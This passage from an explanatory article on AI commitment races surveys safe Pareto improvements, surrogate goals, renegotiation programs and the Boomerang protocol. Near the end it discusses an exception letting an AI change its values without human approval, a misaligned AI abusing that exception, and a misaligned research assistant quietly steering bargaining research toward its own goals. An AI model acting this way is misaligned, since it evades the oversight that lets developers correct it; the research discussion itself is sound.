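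The author soon became less confident in the solution, and in a note dated 13 April gave it a 75% chance of working. The author's concern was that before committing, an agent might accidentally imagine its opponent accurately enough to be open to the opponent's threats. On 16 April the author reported a different kind of problem, a "potentially fatal flaw".

The flaw involves opponents that have become what the post calls rocks with ultimatums, agents that make one demand and can't respond to anything. The post advises never yielding to them, so that nobody has a reason to become one. But suppose an agent makes an exception and yields to any rock that became a rock without foreseeing the exception. Such rocks would have existed anyway, so yielding to them seems to encourage nobody, and it avoids a fight. If every careful agent reasons this way, an agent can win by becoming a rock, as long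 as it doesn't know that this will work. DiGiovanni had quoted an earlier writer, Udell, who argued that a program could beat Yudkowsky in a commitment race only "by accident" in this way. Udell meant this as reassurance, but it's less reassuring if people are about to build many AIs that don't understand what they are doing.

A commenter defended refusal on other grounds, arguing that refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, so it doesn't matter whether the rock itself can respond. If unfair agents often turned themselves into rocks and hid their origins, others would learn to suspect and refuse all rocks, and the trick would stop working. The post's author thought this might be a better account than the one in the post. It requires a careful agent's refusal to influence simpler minds that can't simulate it, which had at first seemed impossible to the author.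 But even a complex mind may decide in simple steps that a simpler mind can anticipate.

The commenter's defence works best when many agents become rocks on purpose. It barely applies to a single AI that locks in an ultimatum because of a mistake in training. After the correction, the author claimed only that the rule might stop a small overlap between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

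### Whether fairness has one answer

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting capable agents to do better comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. He doubted that two perfectly sane and highly intelligent agents who know all about each other would have to defect, so he invented TDT, which he believes gives them an alternative. He recommended being equally suspicious of stories in which whoever commits first gets $9, especially when the winner is supposed to be the agent with less computing power.

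One reply questioned whether the analogy holds. Both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can see that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection, and their positions are identical, so it's easy to see which outcome they should agree on. In games where the players' positions differ, several outcomes may look fair. Even the Prisoner's Dilemma contains a bargaining problem if the players can submit programs that use random numbers. With the payoffs from Dai's 2009 example, one player could submit a program that cooperates 21% of the time, and only if the other player always cooperates. The other player would then expect 1.05, barely more than the 1 from mutual defection, while the first would expect 5.79.

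In the same reply, the commenter suggested that the disagreement might depend on whether all superintelligent agents will adopt the same way of making decisions and expect each other to do so. The commenter thought they might not, because well-informed people still disagree about what it means to win in the standard thought experiments. DiGiovanni similarly argued that an agent following CDT can bind itself in advance wherever others will see the commitment and respond to it, so competition gives it little reason to adopt a theory like Yudkowsky's for cases where nobody can see the commitment.

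Human disagreement is weak evidence about superintelligence, since people also disagreed for centuries about questions that later had clear answers. But those answers didn't depend on what other people believed, whereas the best way to bargain depends partly on how everyone else bargains. An even split of $10 between strangers also doesn't show that agents would agree in harder cases, because almost every rule of fairness recommends it. In the division of 12 units of energy, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules give different answers, and two agents could understand both rules perfectly and still prefer different ones. Yudkowsky's procedure of successive offers is meant for agents with different ideas of fairness, but he expects sufficiently smart agents to play in a way that doesn't reward attempts to exploit them. Soto regards playing that way as itself a notion of fairness, and neither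 he nor DiGiovanni has seen a convincing argument that greater intelligence would lead agents to share a notion of fairness before they have to commit.

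## Formal proposals for making commitments less dangerous

If even very capable agents may disagree about what is fair, some of their commitments will clash. Several researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a clash less damaging, or to let an agent withdraw a bad commitment before it does harm.

### A substitute for war

Suppose two AIs want to divide 100 units of a resource. Each has bound itself to demand 60, and if neither gives way, they fight a war that leaves both with nothing. Now suppose that before making any demands, they had agreed to settle any clash by running a simulated war and honouring its result. They would still demand 60 each and fail to agree, but the simulated war would leave each of them with 30 and waste the other 40. If one of them had demanded less and they had reached a deal, the agreement to simulate would have made no difference.

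A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. To adopt one, AIs don't have to agree on a fair split or know how likely a war would have been. Kokotajlo's two AGIs could have kept their different rules of fairness and still gained from agreeing to an SPI.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, gave the idea a precise form. In their setting, the players hand a game over to representatives whose judgment they trust but whose choices they can't predict. Call the game Γ, and let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the representatives play it as well as they can. The players can instead tell them to play a different game, Γˢ, which allows only some of the original actions and may attach different payoffs to them. Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, with certainty,

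u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

for every player, where u stands for the players' true payoffs and not the ones they gave their representatives. A change that helps only on average doesn't qualify, because players who can't predict their representatives can't work out the average.

In their main example, two countries called Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or hold back, and can send either an army or just its leader. A country with an army gets 5 against a country without one, which gets −5, so both normally send armies. The other payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first:

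| | Both send armies | Both send only leaders | What the representatives must assume about leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each country tells its representative to leave the army at home and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one, since a country without an army would otherwise risk invasion.

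Oesterheld and Conitzer then make two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that the representatives never choose an action that does worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The last column of the table has the same structure as the first, so whenever the representatives would have gone to war, they now both send leaders to demand the desert. Each country gets 1 instead of −3, and nothing else changes.

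In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each representative demands the desert a quarter of the time, so they go to war one time in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's expected payoff from 0.75 to 1. Neither country needs to know these odds to see that the new instructions can't leave it worse off.

Sometimes one player can make a safe improvement alone. In another of their examples, two robots share a resource, and the second guards it closely because the first will otherwise steal. Guarding slows both robots down. The first robot's owner can forbid it to steal, but tell it to choose between projects as though it were still stealing and the second were still guarding. The second robot can then stop guarding, and both owners gain while the robots choose the same projects as before.

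The guarantee also means that an SPI can remove the waste from a clash but can't take anything from a player who would have won. Suppose the representatives will reach an outcome worth 4 to one player and nothing to the other, with each player equally likely to get the 4. An outcome worth 3 to each would be better for both on average, but it isn't safe, because the player who would have got 4 would lose 1.

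There may also be several SPIs. If both leaders demand the whole desert, Aliceland might prefer an SPI that gives it to Aliceland, and Bobbesia might prefer one that gives it to Bobbesia. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They suggest that a player can accept whichever SPI the others want, provided no further safe improvement is available, since even its least favourite will usually be better than war. This is good advice for a player with no better option, but an opponent who expects this will propose its own favourite.

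*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the method to choices between games. Whether to let two people play Chicken or give them $5 each depends on how they would play Chicken. But for some pairs of games, one can show that every player does better in one than in the other without predicting how they would play either.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal given to an agent that the party it represents doesn't share. For example, a country's representative might treat a harmless clash between leaders as a disaster, though the country doesn't. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed giving agents such goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea. The term comes from Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

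In Baumann's example, Alice worries that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice gives in as often as before, because she really does care about the sphere, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she is still alive. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cares about preventing people from burning money.

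Bob has to believe that Alice's goals have changed. Baumann noted that once they have, she has a reason to keep the change secret, because nobody can threaten her with a sphere without knowing that she minds it. He thought she should therefore announce the change before making it. This might be easier for an AI, because others could simulate it, or its builders could give it the surrogate goal from the start.

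The new threat should also be about as attractive to Bob as the old one. If it is more attractive, he will make more threats. If it is less attractive, he may want to punish Alice for changing her goals, and he will direct that punishment at her life, because she cared about her life when she decided to change. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann pointed out that Alice and Bob will usually not know exactly how attractive the two threats are.

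Yudkowsky objected that the arrangement isn't stable. Once Alice cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replied that Alice could bind herself not to change her goals again. He added that an updateless agent could adopt a policy of taking threats about spheres seriously without changing its goals. Either way, the proposal itself depends on a commitment that others find credible.

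### Whether cheaper conflict invites higher demands

The two AIs dividing 100 units each kept demanding 60 after agreeing on a substitute for war. But an AI has less reason to avoid a clash if it gets 30 from one instead of nothing.

Suppose that each AI either insists on 60 or is willing to accept 40, and that they split the resource evenly if neither insists. If both insist, they fight a war that leaves both with nothing. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each insists 20% of the time and expects 48. If they adopt the substitute and still insist only 20% of the time, each expects 49.2. But if they adjust to the new payoffs, each insists half the time and expects only 45, so making conflict less destructive leaves both worse off.

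In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the representatives don't adjust, because they are instructed to treat a clash as just as bad as before. But somebody has to choose or train the representatives, and an AI developer who expects clashes to do little harm might build a tougher bargainer.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda proposes that an agent accept an SPI only if the other side would have made the same demands without the agent's participation. This protects the agent from an opponent who raises its demands because the agent accepted the SPI. It doesn't protect the agent from an opponent who demands 60 from everyone, instead of 50, because it expects most of them to accept. The agent also has the same trouble verifying this condition as Clippy had verifying Friendly's promise.

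### Programs that renegotiate

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players can't say how likely a clash is. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) asked whether players would each choose to use an SPI if they had beliefs about that likelihood, possibly wrong ones, and wanted the highest expected payoff.

They studied program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In their example, two AI assistants have to choose a time for their employers to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, and the second slot is worth the reverse. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the employers don't meet and both get nothing. This may happen if each employer is so confident the other's program will yield that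 they submit a program that always chooses their own favourite slot.

A renegotiation program avoids this as follows:

1. It contains a default program, which makes whatever demands its owner would have made anyway.
2. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, it follows the default.
3. If the other program does renegotiate, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
4. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

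The two assistants might both propose the third slot, for example, and get 1 each instead of nothing.

A player seems to have nothing to lose by submitting such a program. The player gets the default outcome if the other side doesn't renegotiate or proposes something different, and something at least as good if the proposals match. This argument requires that nobody treats a player worse for being willing to renegotiate, and DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain of this.

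The programs still have to propose the same improvement, which could bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, meaning that no other outcome there is better for one player without being worse for the other. A program can also let its set depend on the other program. Without this option, a player who added a modest fallback to reach agreement with stubborn opponents might end up with that fallback against an opponent who would have accepted something better.

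They proved that, under their assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that guarantees at least the Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome of the game. In the scheduling example it is 1 for each player, so neither has to end up with nothing.

The guarantee is much weaker for the two AIs dividing 100 units. If they could choose any split, giving everything to one of them would be efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff is zero. The theorem then guarantees them no more than they would have after the war, so it does not guarantee them 30 each. If the war would also destroy 50 units of what each already owned, the guarantee would protect them from that additional loss. If the only possible deals gave each side between 40 and 60, each would be guaranteed at least 40.

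A program can offer its opponent a fallback worth no more than the opponent's worst efficient outcome. The opponent then can't gain by holding out for the fallback, since it could get at least as much by giving in completely. If the guaranteed fallback were more generous, the opponent might refuse a deal in order to get it. This limit follows the same principle as Yudkowsky's rule for the Ultimatum Game, but it avoids having to decide what is fair. DiGiovanni and colleagues also showed that players can hold beliefs that keep them from doing any better than the guarantee.

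The result depends on strong assumptions: the players know each other's payoffs, their programs read each other perfectly, and everyone submits a program at the same time. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores SPIs that rely on commitments that others can check after the game, which should be easier to arrange. The assumption of simultaneous choice is more troubling for commitment races, because the agents want to go first. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but hasn't yet checked this precisely.

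The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also fail. An opponent might demand more from anyone who uses an SPI, without examining how that particular SPI works. Such an opponent would resemble Soto's, who punishes people for their idea of fairness. The Center on Long-Term Risk also credits Lukas Finnveden with spotting a flaw in the published algorithm. The algorithm offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of program, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional on the opponent's restraint would probably fix this, though the group has yet to confirm the fix formally.

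### Revising a policy after a surprise

SPIs leave the agents' demands in place. *Open-minded updatelessness* (July 2023) instead considers when an agent should give up a commitment because it overlooked something when it committed. An agent may be unaware of a possibility, like someone who has never heard of one of the rules of a board game. This is different from being uncertain which of several known possibilities is true. An agent that commits in a hurry is more likely to miss a possibility entirely.

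Suppose Alice is playing Chicken against a driver who moves first but can perfectly predict what she will do. The payoffs are those of the first Chicken example. A normal driver goes straight only if he predicts that she will swerve. A "crazy" driver goes straight whatever she does. He need not be irrational, since he may have committed himself because of an idea of fairness that Alice has never thought of. Her possible results are:

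- The other driver is normal.
  - Her policy is to go straight whatever he does, so he swerves and she gets 1.
  - Her policy is to swerve if he goes straight, so he goes straight and she gets −1.
- The other driver is crazy.
  - Her policy is to go straight whatever he does, so they crash and she gets −10.
  - Her policy is to swerve if he goes straight, so she gets −1.

At first Alice is unaware that crazy drivers exist, so she adopts the policy of always going straight and expects a payoff of 1. Then she sees the other driver going straight, and it occurs to her that the driver might be crazy.

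An agent that updates on what it sees will swerve, because a payoff of −1 is better than −10. A "closed-minded" updateless agent ignores its discovery and crashes. An open-minded updateless agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy drivers at the outset if it had thought of them, and then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability.

If the revised probability is p, always going straight is worth 1 − 11p and swerving is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if p is above 2/11, or about 18%. If she decides she should have said 30%, she swerves. If she decides on 10%, she keeps going and crashes, even though she can now infer that the driver in front of her is crazy. She differs most from an agent that updates in the ordinary way in this case, because she has revised her starting beliefs but still refuses to let the other driver's move change her policy.

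An open-minded driver can do worse in bargaining. If a normal driver can foresee that thinking about crazy drivers will lead her to estimate their share at 30% and swerve, he goes straight on purpose to make her think of them. She then gets −1 from him instead of 1. By her own revised beliefs, this is still better than always going straight, which would have averaged −2.3. But if only 1% of drivers are really crazy, always going straight averages 0.89, and she loses nearly 2 points per game because of her mistaken estimate.

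An agent could avoid this exploitation by revising its policy only when opponents can't take advantage of the revision. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best according to its revised beliefs. The paper favours following the revised beliefs, because otherwise Alice could remain committed to crashing into a driver she should have planned for.

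A commenter, Dagon, objected that the power to revoke a commitment hurts an agent whose opponent may commit in the meantime. Dagon argued that Alice should just have assigned some probability to being wrong about her opponents, then decided whether to commit. The reply was that allowing for unknown possibilities may make her more careful, but it doesn't tell her what to do once she discovers a particular one.

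Kokotajlo's more serious objection was that the race starts again. If acting crazy leads others to revise their starting beliefs and give in, agents will want to commit to crazy strategies as soon as they can. A defender of the proposal answered that this is no worse than if Alice had known about crazy drivers from the start, since she would have wanted to swerve then too. Kokotajlo replied that the same could be said of ordinary exploitation. He did think it plausible that an agent's starting beliefs are harder to influence than its current ones, which might ease the problem.

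How much being open-minded helps Alice depends on how she arrives at her 30%. If she bases it on how the drivers she might meet came to exist, one driver acting crazy may not change it much. If she raises it whenever someone threatens her, being open-minded offers little protection. *Open-minded updatelessness* assumes a method for setting these probabilities but does not provide one.

### Commitments that come back

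An agent could also delay when a commitment becomes binding. The Boomerang protocol, a proposal from the training project that Clifton supervised, would give every agent a last chance to withdraw. The name comes from the image of a driver who throws out her steering wheel and can catch it when it flies back.

Agents would publish their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or one run by a powerful international body. The system would record the time of each commitment, which would stay revocable for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the agent would submit a sealed decision to confirm or withdraw the commitment, and reveal it after the period ends. An agent could make its decision depend on another agent's only if the other agent's commitment becomes final first.

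Suppose two drivers each lose 100 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. After one second, Alice commits to going straight. Bob doesn't notice in time and makes the same commitment a second later. Under ordinary rules, they would crash. Under this proposal, Alice confirms her commitment, and Bob submits a decision to withdraw his if she confirms hers. When they reveal their decisions, only Alice's commitment becomes binding, and Bob swerves.

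Bob could still confirm his commitment and hope that Alice withdraws hers, but that would be better for him only if he thought she was more than about 73% likely to withdraw. Since both know who came first and only Bob can make a conditional decision, each has a fairly clear idea of what the other will do.

The delay might create another race. If agents could end the waiting period early, each would rush to make its commitment final, so the protocol gives everyone the same fixed period. An agent might also try to make its commitment credible early by revealing its sealed decision. To prevent this, the rules let anyone who learns the decision early cancel the commitment. Agents might also race to submit their sealed decisions, because submitting one straight away could hint that the agent doesn't intend to withdraw. The protocol therefore forbids sealed decisions until part of the waiting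 period has passed.

The author accepts that there will still be a race to publish first, but aims to confine the hurry to that moment, so that everyone has time afterwards to notice clashes and look for something better. For example, Bob might offer that if Alice stops, he will stop too, announce that she is the braver driver, and pay her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. Another rule lets Alice make her decision depend on whether Bob keeps this promise, even though his commitment becomes final after hers.

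So publishing first is still a big advantage, and Alice wins because she was a second faster. An agent might also try to get round the rules by stating its decision publicly and paying a reliable intermediary to seal it, and the author left open how to stop this. Another might go straight regardless, to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Dagon raised the same objection to this protocol as to open-minded updatelessness, that a commitment one can withdraw is less effective in a contest that the stronger commitment wins.

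The author thought the hardest part would be persuading people to use the system. Agents will use it only if committing there is easier or more credible than committing elsewhere, and an agent that can bind itself by editing its own code doesn't have to wait. The protocol therefore suits companies and governments that depend on shared institutions better than it suits the self-modifying AIs in Kokotajlo's post. It can't help agents that interact only by predicting each other, since they have no shared clock.

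### Choosing which facts to ignore

These proposals treat a commitment as a fixed demand or policy. Soto had described an agent's choice of which facts to let affect its actions, and in February 2024 he also formalized this choice. By his definition, an agent updates on a fact if it would have acted differently had the fact been different.

Suppose an agent might learn three things before dividing some energy with a rival:

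- p: how much energy there is
- q: what the rival has demanded
- r: which rule of fairness the rival uses

An updateless commitment is then a set of facts to ignore. With three facts there are eight such sets, from the empty set, which is no commitment, to the set of all three. An agent that ignores q and r is more updateless than one that ignores only q. But if one agent ignores only q and another ignores only r, neither is more updateless, because each uses a fact that the other ignores. Agents therefore can't all be ranked on a single scale from flexible to stubborn.

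Real agents can't choose from a complete list, because they haven't thought of every fact they might learn. Soto's agent instead chooses a program to filter the facts. It may know that the program accepts p and rejects q without knowing what the program will do with many other facts. The agent can study the program further or stop and commit, but further study may teach it things it would have done better to ignore. It therefore faces the same trade-off over how long to calculate when it chooses a filter.

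A crude filter, such as one that rejects any message containing the word "dare", would be easy for others to predict, but it would block harmless messages and miss threats worded differently. A filter that ran a copy of the agent's own reasoning would judge messages better but be harder to predict, and a threat might influence the copy while it decided whether to let the threat through. Clifton's deliberation module would face the same problem. Facts are also rarely independent, so an agent that learns how much energy there is may learn something about what its rival will demand.

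Soto's formalism makes it easier to state what an agent is choosing, but it doesn't give a rule for which facts to ignore. He doubted that developing it further would help much with that question and thought researchers would have to study particular kinds of information and ways of deliberating instead.

### Adopting a safeguard in time

All of these proposals require agents to think or make arrangements before they bind themselves irrevocably, and in a commitment race each agent is under pressure to skip that step. In the 100-unit example, a substitute for war is worth 30 to an AI if the two clash. With real war as the alternative, they clash 4% of the time, so the substitute is worth 1.2 on average. If arranging it gives the rival time to commit first, the AI may have to accept 40 instead of getting 60. The AI will therefore skip the arrangement if the delay raises the chance of that loss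 by more than 6 percentage points. An AI that wrongly puts the chance of a clash at 1% will tolerate an increase of only 1.5 points, so the substitute, like Clifton's careful commitment, appeals least to overconfident agents.

SPIs have an advantage here because they don't require anyone to lower a demand. An AI that has already committed to demanding 60 could still accept a substitute for war, as long as it hasn't also committed to fighting a real one. Kokotajlo's AGIs had committed to punishing bullies, so they might be unable to accept a substitute. Surrogate goals may have to be adopted even earlier, before an AI commits to any demands. Otherwise, the AI can set its demands without considering what happens if someone carries out a threat against the surrogate.

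An open-minded agent may also come under pressure to become closed-minded, because others can predict a fixed policy more easily and are therefore more likely to yield to it. The Boomerang protocol's author expected agents to accept its rules most readily before they knew whether they would be the fast ones, and expected an agent that already had an advantage in making ruthless commitments to oppose the rules.

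## How the problem was described and tested from 2025 on

The Center on Long-Term Risk took up the question of timing in 2026. It held a workshop in February on how AI companies might make safe Pareto improvements more likely and published a research agenda in April, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. That agenda, DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, illustrates the danger with two AIs that want the same resource. Each can hand over to a successor that is bound to demand 60% of it, and each needs some time to verify what the other has done. If both create successors before either can verify what the other did, the successors' demands add up to 120%.

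DiGiovanni's scenario is Schelling's bargaining by letter, with software in place of the post. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, AGIs rewrote their own code and clashed years later because they had different ideas of fairness. DiGiovanni's AIs might agree completely about fairness, and they bind themselves in a more ordinary way, by delegating to an agent whose instructions others can audit.

Even a short verification delay can lead to clashes if both sides hurry. Suppose each AI commits at a random moment within a 30-day period, verification takes three days, and an AI that has seen a demand for 60% settles for 40%. The two clash if they commit within three days of each other, which has a 19% chance of happening. If both hurry and commit at a random moment in the first six days, the chance rises to 75%. With one-day verification, the chance would be 7% over 30 days and 31% over six, so hurrying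 could more than cancel the benefit of faster verification.

Each AI could promise to drop its demand if it found that the other's demand was incompatible. DiGiovanni points out that an AI might refuse to promise this because an opponent that expected it to back down could safely demand more, a difficulty that has not changed since 2019.

### Safeguards in place of a decision theory

Yudkowsky had looked for a way of making decisions that would keep a sound agent out of commitment races. DiGiovanni starts from the possibility that even advanced AIs won't agree on what is fair, and asks how to make their conflicts less destructive.

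In one of his examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. One insists on a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. With renegotiation programs, both keep these demands, but each proposes that if they fail to agree, they will fight for control without doomsday devices. This safeguard achieves much less than an agreement would, but they can adopt it without settling whether 50% or 80% is reasonable.

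DiGiovanni sets aside the old question of whether an updateless agent needs to make commitments, and counts the decision to follow UDT as a commitment. Kokotajlo had also compared becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so the concept has hardly changed. DiGiovanni's proposals differ in that they don't require anyone to find the right theory first.

Some readers still thought a theory would be enough. One replied to the agenda by pointing to the policy of refusing excessive demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. The answer was much the same as DiGiovanni's in 2023, that an opponent may have committed itself before the policy could deter it.

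Two months after the agenda, DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, set out what two AIs can do before they bargain. Bargaining starts at a time T, when each knows which program the other has committed to. Before T, an AI can do any of the following:

- commit to a program, or to some limit on the programs it will use
- open or close a channel through which it would learn of the other's commitments
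- prepare, for example by thinking longer or by developing better ways to prove what it has committed to

A program's demands can depend on the other AI's program. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove that the other program would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Two copies of this program could settle on an even split, but the program would fight one that insisted on 70%.

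Closing a channel resembles Wentworth's blindfold. An AI might want to follow a sophisticated program before it can prove that it will. In the meantime, an opponent might make an aggressive commitment to try to influence it, so the AI closes the channel to show that this won't work. DiGiovanni adds that this is risky, because the opponent might do the same. Kokotajlo had defined going first by what each agent knows about the other. In DiGiovanni's account, an agent partly chooses what to know, and can keep that choice open while it makes smaller commitments, such as never accepting less than half.

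For simplicity, the model leaves out private information, reputation and commitments that others can only partly believe. It also leaves out the choices of the AIs' developers, so developers can't use it alone to decide what to do.

DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the AIs have accurate beliefs about each other or that they play an equilibrium. This matters for races because the worst outcomes in Chicken come from drivers who misjudge each other, so assuming an equilibrium leaves most of the danger out of the analysis. Another 2026 post, listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, calls the equilibrium assumption confused and recommends placing constraints on agents' beliefs instead. However, such a theory predicts little without good reason to think that AIs will hold some beliefs about one another and not others.

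### Asking developers to keep an option open

In 2019 Kokotajlo wrote that solving bargaining might prove more important than giving an AI the right values. DiGiovanni asks AI developers for much less. He expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without outside help, but he worries that an earlier AI, or the people in charge of it, might accidentally make this impossible. He wants to persuade technical staff at AI companies to prevent this where doing so takes little effort, and says he isn't pressing for demanding or far-reaching changes in training. One simple measure would be to include good material about SPIs in the training data.

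DiGiovanni gives an example of how a sensible-looking safety rule could accidentally be harmful. Developers who have never thought about surrogate goals might strictly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to give approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult anyone.

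He thinks this exception would add very little risk. That depends on the AI applying it honestly, because a misaligned AI could describe a change it wanted for other reasons as a surrogate goal, or decide too readily that it couldn't reach a human. The example is also extreme, since most of what the developers wanted to protect is already gone by the time the exception applies. But it does show how a rule written for one danger can remove a defence against another.

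DiGiovanni hopes to collect scenarios like this into a short checklist of warning signs for developers and AIs. He concedes that a checklist may be the wrong tool if most of the risk comes from "broad commitment race dynamics that are hard to robustly intervene on". Kokotajlo's post was about those dynamics. In the agenda, DiGiovanni treats them as one of the conditions in which a safeguard may have to work, and proposes no direct way to slow them down.

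Keeping the option open may also require acting early. An AI that expects most opponents to accept a substitute for war may raise its demands and end up in a real war with an opponent that refuses the substitute. The AI could avoid causing this by making the demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its opponent would refuse. DiGiovanni calls this foreknowledge independence. He isn't sure that it is necessary, though some researchers on SPIs consider it important.

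If it is necessary, the case for adopting a surrogate goal before setting any demands is stronger. DiGiovanni also considers the possibility that SPIs are harder to agree on once one side has committed. If so, an AI that commits second could lose the chance to agree on one. A developer would then have a deadline for adopting the safeguard, and rivals with the same deadline might rush each other into adopting it.

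An agent may also refuse a safeguard as a tactic. Another 2026 post in the Center on Long-Term Risk's list discusses why an agent might expect to do better without an SPI, and the obstacles it covers include signalling aggressiveness. For example, a driver who turns down a softer bumper before a game of Chicken is easier to believe when she says she'll go straight, or at least seems less likely to be planning for a crash she expects to survive comfortably.

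### What to leave to wiser AIs

One reader of the 2026 agenda asked, as Dai had in 2019, why people shouldn't leave such problems to a superintelligent AI. The reply was that AIs or people might remove that option before such an AI exists.

A natural compromise is to have AIs become wiser before they do anything irreversible in an unfamiliar area. Some of the wisdom they need would be hard to test for. An AI that designs a bad bridge finds out when the bridge falls down, but it can't learn by experiment which decision theory is correct, because it judges whether a result was a success partly by using its decision theory. People who hand such questions to an AI are relying on the attitudes it starts with, which may be poor even if the AI excels at everything with a clear score.

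A commitment to defer to one's wiser self can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an AI promises to do whatever the wisest version of its present self would have wanted, and defines that version as one that keeps its present rules for assigning initial probabilities. Years later, it concludes that rational belief doesn't work through initial probabilities, but its promise still holds it to the old rules. Unlike the open-minded driver described earlier, who could revise her estimate of how many drivers were crazy, this AI would have to revise its idea of what an estimate is, and its promise doesn't allow for that.

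DiGiovanni plans to leave some questions to AI research assistants, including how an AI's attitude to decision theory would affect its willingness to use SPIs. He warns that these attitudes don't correct themselves, so the attitudes of early AIs and their builders may influence what later AIs do even if nobody locks anything in. In his experience, current models help with some tasks but are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when they have plenty of background material. He is building a benchmark to test skills such as finding errors in a theoretical claim and telling strong objections from ones that only sound strong.

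He isn't very worried that a misaligned assistant would sabotage the research, because SPIs are supposed to make every party better off. That is a fair reason to expect help with the general idea, but a weaker one when there are several SPIs to choose from, since an assistant could recommend the one that best suits its own goals and still leave nobody worse off.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) challenges the common view that people should put off lasting agreements until they have had time to reflect. It argues that some deals are attractive only while nobody knows how things will turn out. Suppose two groups each have an even chance of controlling all 100 units of a resource after AGI arrives, and each values an amount by its square root, so each additional unit matters less. Without a deal, each group expects a value of 5. If they agree now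 to share equally, each is certain of about 7.1. If they wait until one group has won, that group will see no reason to give up half of what it has.

As in Oesterheld's multiverse, knowing more removes the reason to cooperate. But the two groups bind themselves together, to terms that both have read, while the agents in a commitment race bind themselves separately and in ignorance. A general rule against early commitments would prevent both kinds. A developer who accepted Forethought's argument and still feared a race would want a rule that distinguished joint commitments from unilateral ones. Such a rule is easier to write than one that distinguishes offers from threats, but it would still allow two parties to commit jointly to threatening a third.

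### From distant civilisations to agents that meet

Kokotajlo had thought the problem would be most serious if acausal trade turned out to be real. In 2026, DiGiovanni listed more ordinary examples: disputes over who gets how much computing power, legal settlements, payment for AIs' work, and the contents of the document that tells a jointly trained successor how to behave. The parties in all of these can exchange messages, and ordinary clock time determines who learns of a commitment first.

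One reason for the change is that companies have begun to deploy AI agents that interact with other agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a shift from conversations between one model and one user to interactions among many systems and people. As a result, more interactions are mixed-motive, meaning the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict, as they do in the game of Chicken and in almost any negotiation.

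People still discuss the acausal version of the problem. DiGiovanni notes that an agent might commit to cooperating with distant agents even though it can't prove its commitment to them, because its choice to cooperate makes it more likely that they will too. People who ask what an AI should understand before it does something irreversible also still often use acausal trade as an example.

The problem has also become a subject for experiments. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) considers agents that influence one another without communicating, and examines how well language models can predict each other when they are isolated. MATS (2025), the training programme in which Chan did the research, published a short summary. To illustrate the stakes, it suggests that unaligned AIs might respect human values because of acausal trade. It also proposes tracking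 models' ability to predict as an indicator of both opportunities and risks.

A low score on this ability would be some reassurance about commitment races, because two AIs that can't predict each other at all can't race in logical time. A high score would be harder to interpret. The better predictor in Chicken ends up swerving, and the score wouldn't show whether a model would try to escape that position by committing itself before it had finished predicting.

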